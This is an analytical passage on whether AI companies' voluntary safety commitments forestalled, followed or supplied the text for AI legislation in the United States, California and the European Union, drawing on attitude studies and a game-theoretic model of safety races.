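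Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want much stricter regulation, even activists and officials, who know more about the subject than most voters and might have been harder to satisfy. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, probably because a law is still useful against companies that stay out.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, considered the opposite possibility, that a company's action draws attention to a problem and convinces people that the problem requires a law. In two studies on practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, they found that company announcements could increase public support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political orientation.

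Malhotra and colleagues looked at demand for rules much stricter than what companies were already doing, while Dana and Nadler looked at support for laws requiring the practice companies had already adopted. Both findings could therefore be true, even though they seem to conflict. A promise by companies may make it easier to pass a law requiring what they promised, but harder to pass a stricter one.

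Neither paper studied AI, so their findings may not apply to it. Most people can judge a promise to stop using plastic bottles, but few can judge whether a developer has properly tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The public may therefore be easier to reassure about AI, or may distrust the whole industry. Opinions in an experiment are also weak evidence of how Congress would vote.

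### Promises with penalties attached

Voluntary commitments look more useful in a model specifically about AI, but only if somebody punishes companies for breaking them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer can follow safety precautions, which take time and money, or ignore them and move *s* times as fast. A developer that always ignores them loses everything with probability *p*. Over many races, developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

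The model has three zones, which depend on the risk of disaster, *p*, and on how many times as fast a developer becomes by ignoring precautions, *s*. If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), careful developers do better, and safe development spreads without any rules. If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Between these values, they would all be better off if everyone were careful, but the careless strategy spreads. When *s* is 1.5, this middle zone runs from a 33% to a 78% risk of disaster.

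A blanket penalty for unsafe development helps in the middle zone, but if it is effective, it also discourages low-risk innovation, which is useful in the model. A regulator could avoid this by punishing risk-taking only in the middle zone, but it would have to know the true risk in advance, and it usually doesn't when the technology is new.

Han and colleagues instead let the two developers agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that breaks it loses speed as a penalty, which either the other developer or an outside institution can impose. A developer that openly refuses to commit faces no penalty, so useful risk-taking continues in the low-risk zone. In the middle zone, careless development becomes less common than with penalties alone, especially where punishment is not very efficient, partly because developers willing to commit will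 race too if a rival refuses, so the rival gains no advantage by refusing.

In the model, every violation is visible, and there are no inspections or false accusations. A violator slows down as soon as its partner or the institution punishes it. Full visibility is a very generous assumption for AI, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company ran the tests it promised. If an inspector noticed only one violation in four, the average penalty would be a quarter as large. Even with full visibility, weak punishment in the model allows some developers to prosper by promising safety and cheating.

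An even bigger problem is that a disaster in the model destroys the careless developer's winnings and harms nobody else, so a 30% risk of disaster can count as good for the group. This assumption may be reasonable for a product whose failure bankrupts its maker, but not for an AI model that helps someone start an epidemic, because the victims had no part in the race.

The paper therefore offers little support for the White House pledges, which carried no penalty. California's SB 53 is closer to the paper's idea, since it lets the attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. But SB 53 requires large developers to write a framework, and Han and colleagues' result depends on developers being free to refuse.

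### What each explanation predicts

Companies may have made their promises in 2023 because they expected a law, or the promises may have held off a law or supplied the text for one. Each possibility implies a different course of events.

| | Answering an expected law | Holding off a law | Supplying the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Promises follow a proposal, and weaken if the threat of a law fades | Promises come before legislators decide, and demand for a law then falls | Company documents come first, and the law follows |
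| Coverage | The companies that the law would cover | Nearly the whole industry | The law extends some companies' practice to others |
| Content | Much the same subjects as the proposal | Less than the proposal would require, but enough to satisfy hesitant supporters | Shared concepts, procedures or wording |
| Conduct once a bill appears | Companies prepare to comply, whether or not they like it | Companies cite their promises as a reason to reject it | Companies support a bill that matches their practice |

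The first two columns overlap a good deal, because a company may respond to a threatened law with a promise in the hope of stopping that law. They differ in whether demand for a law fell after the promise and whether opponents of the law used the promise as an argument against it.

### The United States

The timing of the voluntary pledges fits quite well with companies responding to an expected law. Senators of both parties had discussed a federal AI agency in May 2023, and the first seven companies signed in July. But the White House had asked for the pledges and negotiated their content, so the companies were also responding to officials who had nothing stronger ready to use.

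Demand for a law did not obviously fall after the pledges. Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework, the strictest plan of the year, seven weeks later. In October, Biden turned part of the promise to share safety information into a legal duty for developers of the largest models. The pledges thus served briefly as the bridge to regulation that the officials who negotiated them had described.

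However, these people already wanted binding rules. Companies making a pledge need to persuade only those who are hesitant, and there is very little evidence about them. The licensing framework never became a bill in 2023, so there was no vote to show which senators would have supported it or had changed their minds.

The later weakening of the promises also fits the idea that companies restrain themselves in response to a threat. Trump revoked the reporting order in January 2025, and OpenAI loosened its safety framework that April. When Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral pause in February 2026, it cited the government's new emphasis on competitiveness and growth as one reason. But competition between developers was also increasing. SB 53 had just taken effect too, so legal pressure from California was growing while pressure from Washington weakened.

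The pledges' broad coverage favoured holding off a law. The 16 companies that eventually signed included most of the leading American developers, which is close to the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. Elon Musk's xAI was the most obvious absence. The pledges' content also favoured holding off a law, since they included no licensing requirement, no independent regulator and no right for victims to sue. A senator who wanted to wait could have argued that the industry had already promised to test its models.

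The companies' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the idea that they acted voluntarily to hold off stricter law. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Congress to require licences for the most capable models, and Microsoft published its plan two months before it signed the pledges. A company trying to prevent a statute would not normally ask for such a demanding one. It might if it expected Congress to do nothing, but there is no good evidence that either company was bluffing. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of broad federal rules did point to the industry's own efforts, but there is no evidence that this argument decided the outcome.

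The case that voluntary commitments supplied text for later law is stronger, but mainly in the states. Biden's executive order covered several of the same subjects as the companies' pledges, but White House staff had worked on both. California's SB 53 required large developers to publish and follow documents like the frameworks companies wrote in 2023, and Anthropic supported the bill partly because it matched what leading developers already did.

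Events in California also fit the combined result of the two attitude papers. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of reasonable care regardless of what a company had promised, and signed SB 53, which mostly made existing practice compulsory. New York's governor accepted the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with rules like California's. This suggests that voluntary frameworks gave politicians an acceptable middle position between a strict law and no law. It is weaker evidence that the frameworks caused the strict bills to fail, because Newsom's main objections to SB 1047 were about which models and uses it covered.

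### Other reasons why Congress did not act

Congress had passed very few AI laws before anyone signed a pledge. Anyone who argues that the pledges held off stricter law has to explain why Congress would have acted differently in 2023 without them, and public interest in ChatGPT only partly explains that.

Party politics also helps explain why Congress passed no binding AI rules for large developers in 2023. Control of Congress was split, and even the senators who wanted AI rules disagreed about whether to create a new agency.

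Hawley and Blumenthal's short bill on Section 230 dealt with companies' protection from lawsuits, which the White House pledges did not mention. If the pledges were the main obstacle to legislation, that bill should have had an easier time, but a single senator stopped it in December 2023. The Thune–Klobuchar bill also failed, even though it relied on self-certification, which industry could accept much more easily than licensing.

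These comparisons are imperfect because Section 230 has its own defenders and Hawley tried to pass that bill by unanimous consent, which is difficult for anything controversial. But Congress could not pass even a mild AI bill, so a voluntary pledge was not needed to stop it from passing a strict one.

Competition with China may also have discouraged strict rules. Several participants in the Senate hearings contrasted American values with China's, and some legislators worried that regulation would let China take the lead. Competition explains the failure of licensing better than the failure of a bill based on self-certification, which would hardly have slowed OpenAI. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted both export controls and licences, so concern about foreign rivals did not turn every senator against regulation. Such concern probably had more influence after January 2025, when the new administration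 made competitiveness a priority.

Under Maxwell and colleagues' model, a federal law may have been so hard to pass that companies needed to offer nothing. The companies could not have been sure of this in July 2023, when AI dominated the news and senators were talking about a new agency. They may have signed partly to guard against a law that was never likely to pass. The White House could also act without Congress, and did so three months later.

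The pledges therefore seem unlikely to have been a major cause of Congress's failure to legislate. They may have made delay more comfortable for legislators who already preferred it.

### The European Union

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so by 2023 nobody had to persuade the EU institutions to start work on a law. In the model's terms, campaigners had avoided much of the cost of organising, and companies would have had to do a great deal voluntarily to make the law unnecessary.

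The White House pledges came too late to influence Parliament's position, which members had adopted five weeks earlier. They could have affected the negotiations that followed, but the companies had made them to the American government, and they gave European officials no rights. By their own terms, the pledges were to last until regulation covered the same issues, which makes them hard to use as an argument that regulation is unnecessary.

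Two other episodes look much more like attempts to hold off a law. In 2022 OpenAI described its own safety measures to the Commission and the Council while arguing against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing enforceable duties on foundation models with codes of conduct and model cards. Their proposal had much better prospects than a company's letter because the three governments had votes in the Council. It would also have covered every developer, which would have removed the objection that irresponsible companies would stay out.

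The governments' effort failed on the main point, but they won some concessions. They argued mainly that untested rules would harm innovation, and they wanted to protect European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, neither of which had signed the White House pledges. These are more likely explanations for the concessions than voluntary safety work by companies.

After the Act passed, the companies behaved much as the first explanation predicts. Most of the large Western developers, including Google, which had criticized the Act, signed the code of practice around the time their legal duties began. Meta refused to sign but still had the same duties. Its refusal would have been a serious weakness if the code had been a substitute for a law.

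The strongest evidence that companies supplied text is the code's safety chapter, which closely resembles the company frameworks of 2023. Unlike in California, the legal duty already existed in the EU when the drafters used these ideas to fill in the detail. The drafters also went beyond the companies' policies, mainly on disclosure.

In the European case, voluntary action may even have helped prevent a delay to binding rules. Companies' earlier frameworks probably made it easier to finish the code in time, and the code gave the EU less reason to postpone the duties on models in 2026, when it delayed its rules for high-risk systems.
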